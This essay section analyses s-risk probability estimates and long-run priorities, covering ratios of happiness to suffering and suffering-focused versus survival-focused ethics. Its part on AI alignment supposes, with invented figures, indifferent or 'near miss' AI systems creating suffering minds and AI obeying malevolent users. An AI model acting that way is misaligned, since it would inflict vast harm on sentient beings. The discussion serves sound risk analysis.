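In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay about catastrophe from out-of-control AI, Bates argues that "means are misleading" in cases like this. His best estimate of that risk is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true figure is more likely than not below 3%. His warning helps anyone who wants to know what the world is probably like, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention still needs the mean, because expected harm depends on it. If a few plausible combinations of figures make an s-risk fairly likely, they matter even if most combinations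 make it unlikely.

### Adding the routes

If five independent routes to an s-risk each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.999⁵, or just under 5 in 1,000. Adding the five probabilities gives almost the same answer, because two rare events seldom happen together.

If all five routes need the same technology, the total barely changes, falling from 0.00499 to 0.00498. But a mistake about the technology becomes much more serious, because it affects every route and listing more routes doesn't protect against it. If the chance that the technology arrives is 0.05 rather than 0.5, every route becomes ten times less likely, and the total drops to about 0.0005.

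The total changes more when routes share several steps. Suppose all five depend on the same powerful actor, so that only the last step is separate. The chance that this actor has the capability, the motive and control is 0.005. The chance that at least one of the five routes then leads to suffering at scale is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. The total is therefore about 0.0034. If the five routes always happened together, the total would be 0.001, the same as for one route.

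The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* relies on adding up "many independent pathways" to catastrophic suffering. It points out that industrial animal farming and authoritarian control would remain dangerous even if digital minds turned out to be impossible. That is true, but without digital minds, those dangers would need astronomical numbers of people or animals to cause suffering on such a large scale, which probably means settling space. The pathways are therefore much less independent in how the suffering grows so large than in how it starts.

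*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* distinguishes risk factors that mainly make s-risks more likely from those that also increase other dangers, including extinction. A factor that increases both s-risks and extinction risk can have mixed effects. For example, bad relations between great powers might make cruel conflicts more likely, but a war that killed everyone would prevent any later s-risk that depended on human civilisation.

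### Routes nobody has thought of

A list of known routes leaves out those that depend on technologies nobody has imagined yet. If the known routes account for half of the total, the estimate in the example doubles from 0.005 to 0.01, and if they account for a tenth, it rises to 0.05. The higher figure fits better with Baumann's suspicion that the known scenarios may be only a small fraction of s-risks.

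Nobody can measure the fraction. The Center for Reducing Suffering supports some allowance for unknown dangers by noting that earlier generations couldn't have pictured the horrors of industrialised war. But the future will also contain safeguards nobody has thought of, which could make the known routes less likely, so an estimate that includes unknown dangers should make some allowance for them too.

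### Risk factors that compound

Multiplying or adding probabilities treats each one as fixed, but the state of society could change many of them at once. This matters for Baumann's guess, in his post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that all four of his risk factors together would be more than four times as bad as one.

He gives examples of how one strength can make up for several weaknesses. In a society with advanced technology and little concern for suffering, politics might still produce fair compromises between values. The few people who cared could then win protections that required little sacrifice from others. In a polarised society that made little effort to prevent s-risks, enforcing a basic rule against deliberate harm could prevent some of the worst outcomes.

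These examples make it plausible that the factors interact, but Baumann's claim needs the interaction to be fairly strong. Suppose that the risk is 1 unit in a world with none of the factors:

| Effect of each factor | One factor | Four factors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 unit | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Multiplies the risk by 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Doubles the risk | 2 | 16 | 8 |

If the factors multiply the risk equally, each has to increase it by about 60% before the ratio exceeds four.

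Researchers could look for evidence in smaller disasters by comparing famines or mass killings in countries that had one, two or more similar weaknesses, such as corrupt courts, bitter political divisions and little public concern for the victims. If the harm grew faster as weaknesses were added than their separate effects would predict, that would support Baumann's claim. He offers no such data and presents the claim as a guess.

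Such a study would have to account for how the weaknesses cause one another. Political hatred can corrupt the courts, for example. Countries would then have several weaknesses at once more often than by chance. That would make the worst combinations more common, even if the weaknesses together did no more harm than the sum of their separate harms.

The factors may also stop mattering in some futures. For example, Baumann notes that weak security against bad actors may be irrelevant if a single agent ends up controlling everything. He is also unsure whether greater concern for suffering would reduce agential s-risks, because compassion can attract threats.

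### What precedents can support

Since no s-risk has ever happened, there is no past frequency to measure. Under one textbook rule, something that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. Counting all of human history as one trial gives a chance of one in three, while counting each of the last 100 centuries as a trial gives about 1% per century.

Neither figure is very informative, because no past society could have caused s-risks. For the same reason, the absence of past s-risks is weak evidence that they are improbable, although DiGiovanni lists the lack of direct evidence as a general reason to think they are.

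Precedents are more useful for judging individual steps. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that s-risks would be new in scale but familiar in mechanism, since human cruelty, human indifference and natural processes have all already caused vast suffering. When multiplying the probabilities of the steps, factory farming could justify a high figure for people's willingness to accept suffering as a by-product, but it isn't evidence about whether anyone will control enough resources to cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

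People can also choose precedents to suit the conclusion they want. Sotala and Gloor point out that about 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste, so having the means to prevent suffering doesn't guarantee that people will use them. They discuss Ben West's more hopeful view that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". For instance, demand for slaves and forced labour fell as machines became more efficient. DiGiovanni adds that health and life satisfaction have improved over time, and that people have extended moral concern to more kinds of beings.

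Daniel also considers the objection that a universe full of suffering seems a very specific outcome, so it might be extremely unlikely unless somebody aimed at it. Sotala and Gloor give a reason to think that good outcomes are the more specific ones. They cite the "Anna Karenina principle", named after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. In many undertakings, such as domesticating an animal, many things must go right, and one failure can ruin the attempt.

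Sotala and Gloor combine this with research on how people respond to good and bad events. On average, people never fully recover from becoming disabled or losing a spouse, but the boost from getting married fades almost completely. They argue that if competition pushes society in more or less random directions, most changes will be bad for people, and the bad effects will last longer than the good ones.

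This argument gives more reason to think that a good future is hard to achieve than that a terrible one is likely. A failed attempt at utopia might be empty, boring, or pleasant but pointless. People also adapt to hardship better than outsiders expect. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of slum dwellers in Calcutta, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than one might guess. They caution that the study mainly measured life satisfaction, and that someone can be satisfied overall and still suffer a great deal.

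### Long lists and long chains

People often give an event a higher total probability when they consider a list of specific causes than when they consider the event as a whole. Someone who hears about twenty routes to an s-risk and gives each a 1% chance, because 1% feels like the lowest reasonable estimate, will get a total of about 18% if the routes are independent. The same person might have said 2% if asked about s-risks in general.

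Althaus and Gloor worry that people may underestimate the risk of large-scale suffering. They cite psychological research on the disjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone. For example, someone might think that a student who writes poetry is more likely to study literature than to study a humanities subject, which is impossible, since literature is one of the humanities. Even people who avoid this contradiction may start from the low probability of each route to large-scale suffering and not adjust upwards enough for the number of routes.

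Althaus and Gloor think people underestimate s-risks. They argue that a powerful agent without compassion could cause vast suffering if just one profitable activity involved it, so the danger doesn't depend on any particular scenario. They also suspect people are too hopeful about the future, partly because thinking about terrible outcomes is unpleasant. Daniel adds that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and they have no example of an s-risk to recall.

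These biases may be weaker in people who write about s-risks. They spend their working lives on these scenarios, and many chose the subject because the danger already seemed serious to them. Fiction also provides vivid examples, including the *Black Mirror* episode that Daniel opened his talk with.

Breaking one route into too many steps can also make an estimate too low. In the worked example, the chance of gaining control without effective opposition was 0.1. Someone could split this into taking power, keeping it, and avoiding foreign intervention. If each step seems to have a 0.3 chance, the product is 0.027, and the estimate for the whole route falls by almost three quarters. Multiplying the chances this way wrongly treats the steps as independent, since an actor strong enough to take power is probably also better at keeping it.

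A simple check is to estimate the overall probability directly, then again from its parts. If the answers are 2% and 18%, at least one must be wrong. The comparison can't show which, but it can keep people from trusting the result of a long calculation more than the guesses that went into it.

### A million to one

Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, perhaps considerably more. They report that notable effective altruists have privately put the ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one, which would make s-risks seem hardly worth considering. Althaus and Gloor think this estimate is far too high, even if extreme happiness is as good as extreme suffering is bad.

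Their main objection is that such an extreme ratio requires enormous confidence. Suppose, for simplicity, that every possible future is the same size and contains only happiness or only suffering. A ratio of a million to one then means the chance of a future of suffering is about one in a million. If the chance is 0.5%, as in the example with five routes, the ratio is only about 200 to one. If someone thinks there is even a 1% chance that their whole picture of the future is wrong, and that happiness and suffering would then be equally likely, they can't consistently give a ratio much higher than 200 to one either.

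This calculation exaggerates the effect of s-risks in which only some of the population suffers. If one mind in 1,000 suffers in the bad futures and the rest are happy, a 0.5% chance of such a future gives a ratio of about 200,000 happy minds to one suffering mind. The calculation also assumes that happiness and suffering are equally likely when one's model fails. An optimist could reply that happiness is still more likely because most people wish to be happy. But the optimist would need a strong argument for a ratio of a million to one, since even a small chance of a very bad future lowers it.

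Even if only one being in a million suffered, that wouldn't rule out an s-risk, because a large enough population could still contain vast numbers of sufferers.

### Very small probabilities

The problem of fanaticism that Rozas raises is most troubling when the probabilities are tiny. The Center for Reducing Suffering illustrates it with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for $100 and promises an infinite amount of money tomorrow. If there is any chance the stranger is telling the truth, handing over the money has an infinite expected payoff, but most people think it would still be foolish.

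The same problem arises with finite stakes. If an action has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of sparing 10³⁰ beings from severe suffering, it spares 10¹⁰ beings on average. That is more than the number of people alive today, so the action would rank above one that was certain to spare everyone on Earth.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that any threshold seems arbitrary, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, but argues that s-risks are likely enough to pass a reasonable one. Daniel likewise denies that he is repeating Pascal's wager, the argument that people should follow religious rules because even a slight chance of hell is too terrible to risk. He says the wager gives no reason to think one religion's hell more likely than another's, whereas worries about s-risks are based on the best available scientific theories and considerable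 knowledge of how the world works.

Daniel's answer is convincing if the probability is near the 0.5% in the example, since people routinely insure against less likely events. It is much less convincing if the probability is one in a billion, which the available evidence doesn't rule out for some of the narrower scenarios. Describing an outcome in scientific terms also doesn't make it likely.

The probability that an s-risk will happen is different from the probability that one person's work will prevent it. Suppose the risk is 0.5% and 100 people working together could reduce it by a hundredth of its size, or 1 in 20,000. Each person's share of that reduction would be only 1 in 2 million, so someone who ignored chances below 1 in a million would see no reason to join. If all 100 reasoned this way, nobody would do the work, even though their combined chance of preventing the disaster would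 be well above that threshold.

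## What follows for long-run priorities

People who agree on how likely an s-risk is can still disagree about what to do. According to Rozas, Baumann's book puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 or higher. Suppose two people accept exactly 1 in 1,000 and assume, for simplicity, that every possible future is the same size and contains either only happiness or only suffering. There are then 999 happy futures for each terrible one. If one of them thinks happiness and suffering matter equally, that person will care most about humanity surviving, while the other, who thinks nothing could make up for a future of extreme suffering, will put preventing that future first.

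### Two ratios

Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, uses two ratios to separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. The normative ratio is how many units of happiness someone thinks it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering. The expected ratio compares the amounts of happiness and suffering they think the future will contain. Baumann expresses the expected ratio as suffering per unit of happiness and multiplies it by the normative ratio. If the product is below 1, the person expects the future to be good on balance, which favours reducing extinction risk. If it is above 1, they expect the future to be bad, which favours reducing s-risks.

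Here is the calculation for a future with 1,000 units of happiness:

| Happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering | Suffering expected per unit of happiness | Product | Value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,000 | 0.001 | +999 |
| 100 | 1/1,000 | 0.1 | +900 |
| 100 | 1/50 | 2 | −1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1/1,000 | 10 | −9,000 |

A person with a normative ratio of 100 would have different priorities if they expected a ratio of 1/50 rather than 1/1,000, and two people who both expect 1/1,000 can have different priorities because their values differ.

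When the product is below 1, survival is worth having, but reducing extinction risk isn't necessarily the best thing to work on. If humanity will very probably survive anyway and the product is 0.1, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth about nine times as much as removing 1% of future suffering. At 0.5 the two are worth about the same. At 0.8, removing the suffering is worth about four times as much, although the future is still good on balance. Real projects won't have effects that match this neatly, and Althaus adds that people should consider how neglected each problem is and what they are good at.

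The ratios are also hard to measure. Althaus thinks there are probably no objective units of happiness or suffering, so "100 to 1" means little until someone says what they are comparing. He suggests asking people to imagine creating a world where *X* people live in a utopia and 100 others suffer extremely, and to give the smallest *X* for which they would create it. Someone who answers one million has a ratio of 10,000 to 1 in this case, but may have a very different ratio in another. Althaus's example is Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour. He concedes that many answers would be guesses, but thinks guessing the numbers often distorts a decision less than guessing what to decide.

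*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, run partly to find out whether people weigh happiness and suffering equally. A commenter on *The psychology of population ethics*, a forum discussion of the study, says the average participant gave suffering more weight. The commenter doubts that philosophers should defer to this judgment, because participants also thought that adding unhappy lives could be good if it raised average happiness.

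### Putting suffering first

Suffering-focused ethical views vary widely in strength. DiGiovanni describes them in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, drawing on work by Lukas Gloor and Magnus Vinding. On the weaker views, an act that increases suffering is acceptable only if it also produces a much greater amount of good. On the stronger ones, some suffering has "lexical priority", meaning no amount of happiness can justify increasing it. The normative ratio is then infinite, so the product is above 1 for anyone who expects any such suffering.

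*Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2023) discusses how lexical priority would work in practice. One difficulty is that almost every act slightly changes the chance that somebody will suffer extremely, so someone who applied the rule strictly would have to judge almost every act by that effect alone, however small.

Other views support similar priorities without relying on a ratio. According to the Asymmetry, creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone can accept this and still think happiness matters as much as suffering for people who already exist. Gloor's "minimal morality" requires only that people avoid foreseeable risks of extremely bad outcomes for others.

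A common argument for giving suffering priority relies on the Very Repugnant Conclusion. If happiness can always outweigh suffering, then any number of hellish lives is acceptable as long as there are enough other lives that are barely worth living. *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* notes that MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to the view he favours.

Concern for suffering doesn't by itself imply a focus on s-risks, since there is plenty of suffering today. DiGiovanni follows Gloor in arguing that the worst futures could be far worse than typical ones. Suppose a typical future contains 1 unit of suffering, and there is a 1% chance of a future with 10,000 units. Removing all suffering from the typical future would prevent about 1 unit. Cutting the chance of the 10,000-unit future from 1% to 0.9% would prevent 10 units on average.

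### Putting survival first

Classical utilitarians who expect the future to contain far more happiness than suffering see human extinction as an enormous loss, because it would prevent the happy lives that might have followed. They also want to prevent s-risks, but usually consider survival more important.

This priority depends on their optimism. Cook (2025) quotes the utilitarian philosopher Roger Crisp, who says only that extinction might be good, and that people should study the question much more than they have.

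Another argument for survival, which DiGiovanni attributes to MacAskill, appeals to option value. If humanity survives, later generations can think carefully about ethics and decide what to do with the future, perhaps including whether to settle space. Extinction would leave nobody to correct a mistake. Even someone who now gives suffering priority might therefore want humanity to survive, in case further reflection changes that view.

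*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who reply that most of the expected harm comes from futures in which indifferent or malicious agents are in control. These agents are the least likely to reflect and change course. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a good future worth 10 units and a 20% chance of a bad one worth −60. The average is −4. If later generations always recognised a bad future in time and chose an empty one worth 0 instead, the average would rise to 8. But if the people in charge of the bad futures don't care, nobody uses the option and the average stays at −4.

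Option value still matters somewhat if some bad futures result from honest mistakes. If later generations could avoid half of them, the average would be 2. Rozendal (2019) nevertheless calls option value "neither clearly positive, nor big" in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*. DiGiovanni adds that if civilisations spread across space before this reflection took place, they might be too far apart to coordinate, even if they all wanted to.

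People who are unsure which moral view is right could also look for goals that most views share. DiGiovanni suggests that s-risk reduction is a good candidate, because people agree more about the badness of severe suffering than about what makes a future good. But survival has wide support too. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) invited forum users to debate these priorities. One sample question was whether any effort to improve the future has as much moral support as reducing extinction risk.

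### Risks to people who can't consent

Knutsson judges the choice by the ethics of imposing risk, without adding up happiness and suffering. If an old hermit with no family swims alone, he risks only his own life, for his own enjoyment. It is much harder to justify exposing other people to great harm when they haven't consented and someone else will benefit.

Knutsson thinks large-scale space settlement for the sake of future happiness is problematic because the possible harm is extreme and future people can't consent to it. The people who would suffer in a bad future are also probably not the people who would be happy in a good one. The victims would therefore never have had a chance of the benefit, unlike a patient who accepts a dangerous operation for a chance of recovery.

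He concludes that people should generally limit measures to prevent extinction to those that don't increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. He thinks people should treat the deaths that extinction would involve like any other mass death, but he denies that extinction is a further moral concern beyond those deaths and its other effects.

One could object that similar reasoning counts against having children, who can't consent to being born and may suffer terribly. In separate work on population ethics, Knutsson accepts an even stronger conclusion, that the best population size is zero. His argument about risk doesn't depend on that conclusion. Someone who thinks having children is usually fine could still accept much of it, because parents can protect and care for a child in ways that nobody can promise the inhabitants of distant galaxies.

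### Stopping or steering technology

Even if vast suffering requires advanced technology, Baumann argues against trying to stop its development, because this would lead to zero-sum fights with people who want the technology's benefits. DiGiovanni gives the example of one group lobbying against space exploration while another lobbies for it. If their efforts cancel out, both groups have wasted money that they could have spent on making exploration safer.

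Baumann's book also says that nobody can realistically halt technological progress. *Can a technology really be stopped?* takes the opposite view, arguing that governments already hold back medicines, housing and nuclear power, often when they shouldn't. These examples show that regulation can delay a technology in one country for decades. Preventing an s-risk this way would require a permanent worldwide halt, unless people used the delay to make the technology safer.

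In a footnote, Baumann objects to trying to stop technology unilaterally but accepts that slower progress could be part of a political compromise. In his book, he recommends steering technology so that safety and moral concern keep pace with it. Steering should provoke less opposition than a general ban because it can preserve most of the technology's benefits. For example, researchers might agree not to make simulated people detailed enough to feel.

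### Changing values

If the agents with most of the power were determined to prevent vast suffering, they would probably succeed. DiGiovanni therefore thinks changing values could reduce every kind of s-risk. He recommends presenting arguments that people with different moral views would be glad to consider, because a campaign for one view may just provoke campaigns against it. He also warns that someone who tries to minimise suffering regardless of anything else, and who poorly understands the consequences, could do great harm.

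Knutsson adds that traits other than compassion are useful. People who are content once they have avoided severe misfortune may feel less need to fill the universe with new beings, and more cautious people may hesitate before creating minds they don't understand.

Widening moral concern to animals and digital minds could reduce suffering that results from indifference, but it could also backfire in at least three ways:

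- People who value such beings might create more of them, and some of these beings might live miserable lives.
- A near miss could be worse if developers had tried to make the AI care about more kinds of beings.
- Threats could be more effective, because there would be more kinds of beings that a threatener could use as hostages.

Rozas thinks cases where wider concern helps are much more plausible than cases where it does harm. That seems right for suffering caused by indifference, since factory farming already shows what a lack of concern can do. It is less clear for near misses and threats, where a rare failure could be bad enough to outweigh many successes.

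### Cruel leaders and conflict

Keeping cruel people out of power only requires changing who governs, not everyone's values. DiGiovanni suggests that AI companies could strengthen their security and internal checks so that no malevolent person gains sole control of a powerful system. He thinks human behaviour may be easier to predict than that of advanced AI, which would make this kind of s-risk easier to prevent. But a government with no cruel people in it could still tolerate something like factory farming.

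Preventing conflict also reduces harm that nobody wants for its own sake. Knutsson proposes helping the victims of aggressive wars recover and defend themselves, which might discourage future aggressors by making such wars less rewarding. This would help people who are suffering now, and someone worried mainly about extinction could support it too. The long-run benefit is a guess, and military aid could prolong or widen a war.

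Political reform might reduce conflict as well. Baumann's book suggests gradually replacing presidential systems with parliamentary ones, and DiGiovanni thinks a political system with more compromise would let a minority win protections for weaker beings. However, many people already work on peace and better government for other reasons, so one more person may achieve less there than in a field with very few researchers.

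### How safer AI could backfire

AI alignment could prevent an indifferent AI from creating minds that suffer as a by-product. But an AI that reliably obeys its user will also obey a malevolent one, and an almost successful attempt at alignment could produce a near miss. Here is an example with invented figures, in which two research programmes both make indifferent AI less likely:

| Type of AI | Chance that it causes an s-risk | Before the research | After programme A | After programme B |
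|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 2% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Near miss | 20% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Obeys its user | 1% | 49% | 58% | 59% |
| Total chance of an s-risk | | 1.69% | 1.78% | 1.59% |

Programmes A and B differ by only one percentage point in how often they lead to a near miss, yet A increases the total risk and B reduces it. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely. Every s-risk also has equal weight in the table, although a near miss might cause far more suffering than the others.

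DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks. He prefers research on how AI systems can avoid destructive conflict, including through surrogate goals, and on how to make near misses less likely. This might require only rough control over an AI's preferences, which could be easier than full alignment. He also wants AI companies to coordinate, because systems trained separately might follow incompatible standards for a fair bargain.

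### Whether anyone can foresee the effects

All of these proposals assume that people can predict some of how their actions will affect the distant future. According to the cluelessness objection, they can't. A small improvement today might fade away, or a chain of unforeseeable events might turn it into a harm. If an improvement has a 1% chance of being undone each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 1 in 23,000.

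DiGiovanni replies that some states last for a very long time once they begin. If the annual chance of reversal were 0.01% instead, the improvement would have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years. People who want to influence the distant future could then focus on influencing which lasting state comes next, without predicting everything that follows. They would still need to know which states are more likely to lead to s-risks, and DiGiovanni accepts that this may be very difficult.

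Another response is to help future generations, who will know more about the dangers but may have less time to prepare. People today could write down what they have learned and encourage norms against taking risks with severe suffering. Baumann warns against leaving everything to later generations, because they might not care enough to act, or a harmful system might already be locked in by then.

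DiGiovanni (2025) distinguishes two ways in which an intervention needs to be robust. Implementation robustness means that it changes what people want it to change, and outcome robustness means that this change makes the future better overall. He also argues that people can't simply ignore effects they are unaware of when they judge whether an intervention helps.

An attempt to reduce the power of sadists could instead increase it, or could do other damage. Publicity about the danger might spread cruel ideas or give a would-be tyrant a plan. A screening test might keep sadists out of power but also exclude people who are willing to punish aggressors, leaving everyone else easier to exploit. Better security and internal checks at AI companies look more robust in both respects, because companies can introduce them without publicising sadism or testing anyone's character. They would also make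 it harder for people with other dangerous motives to seize control.
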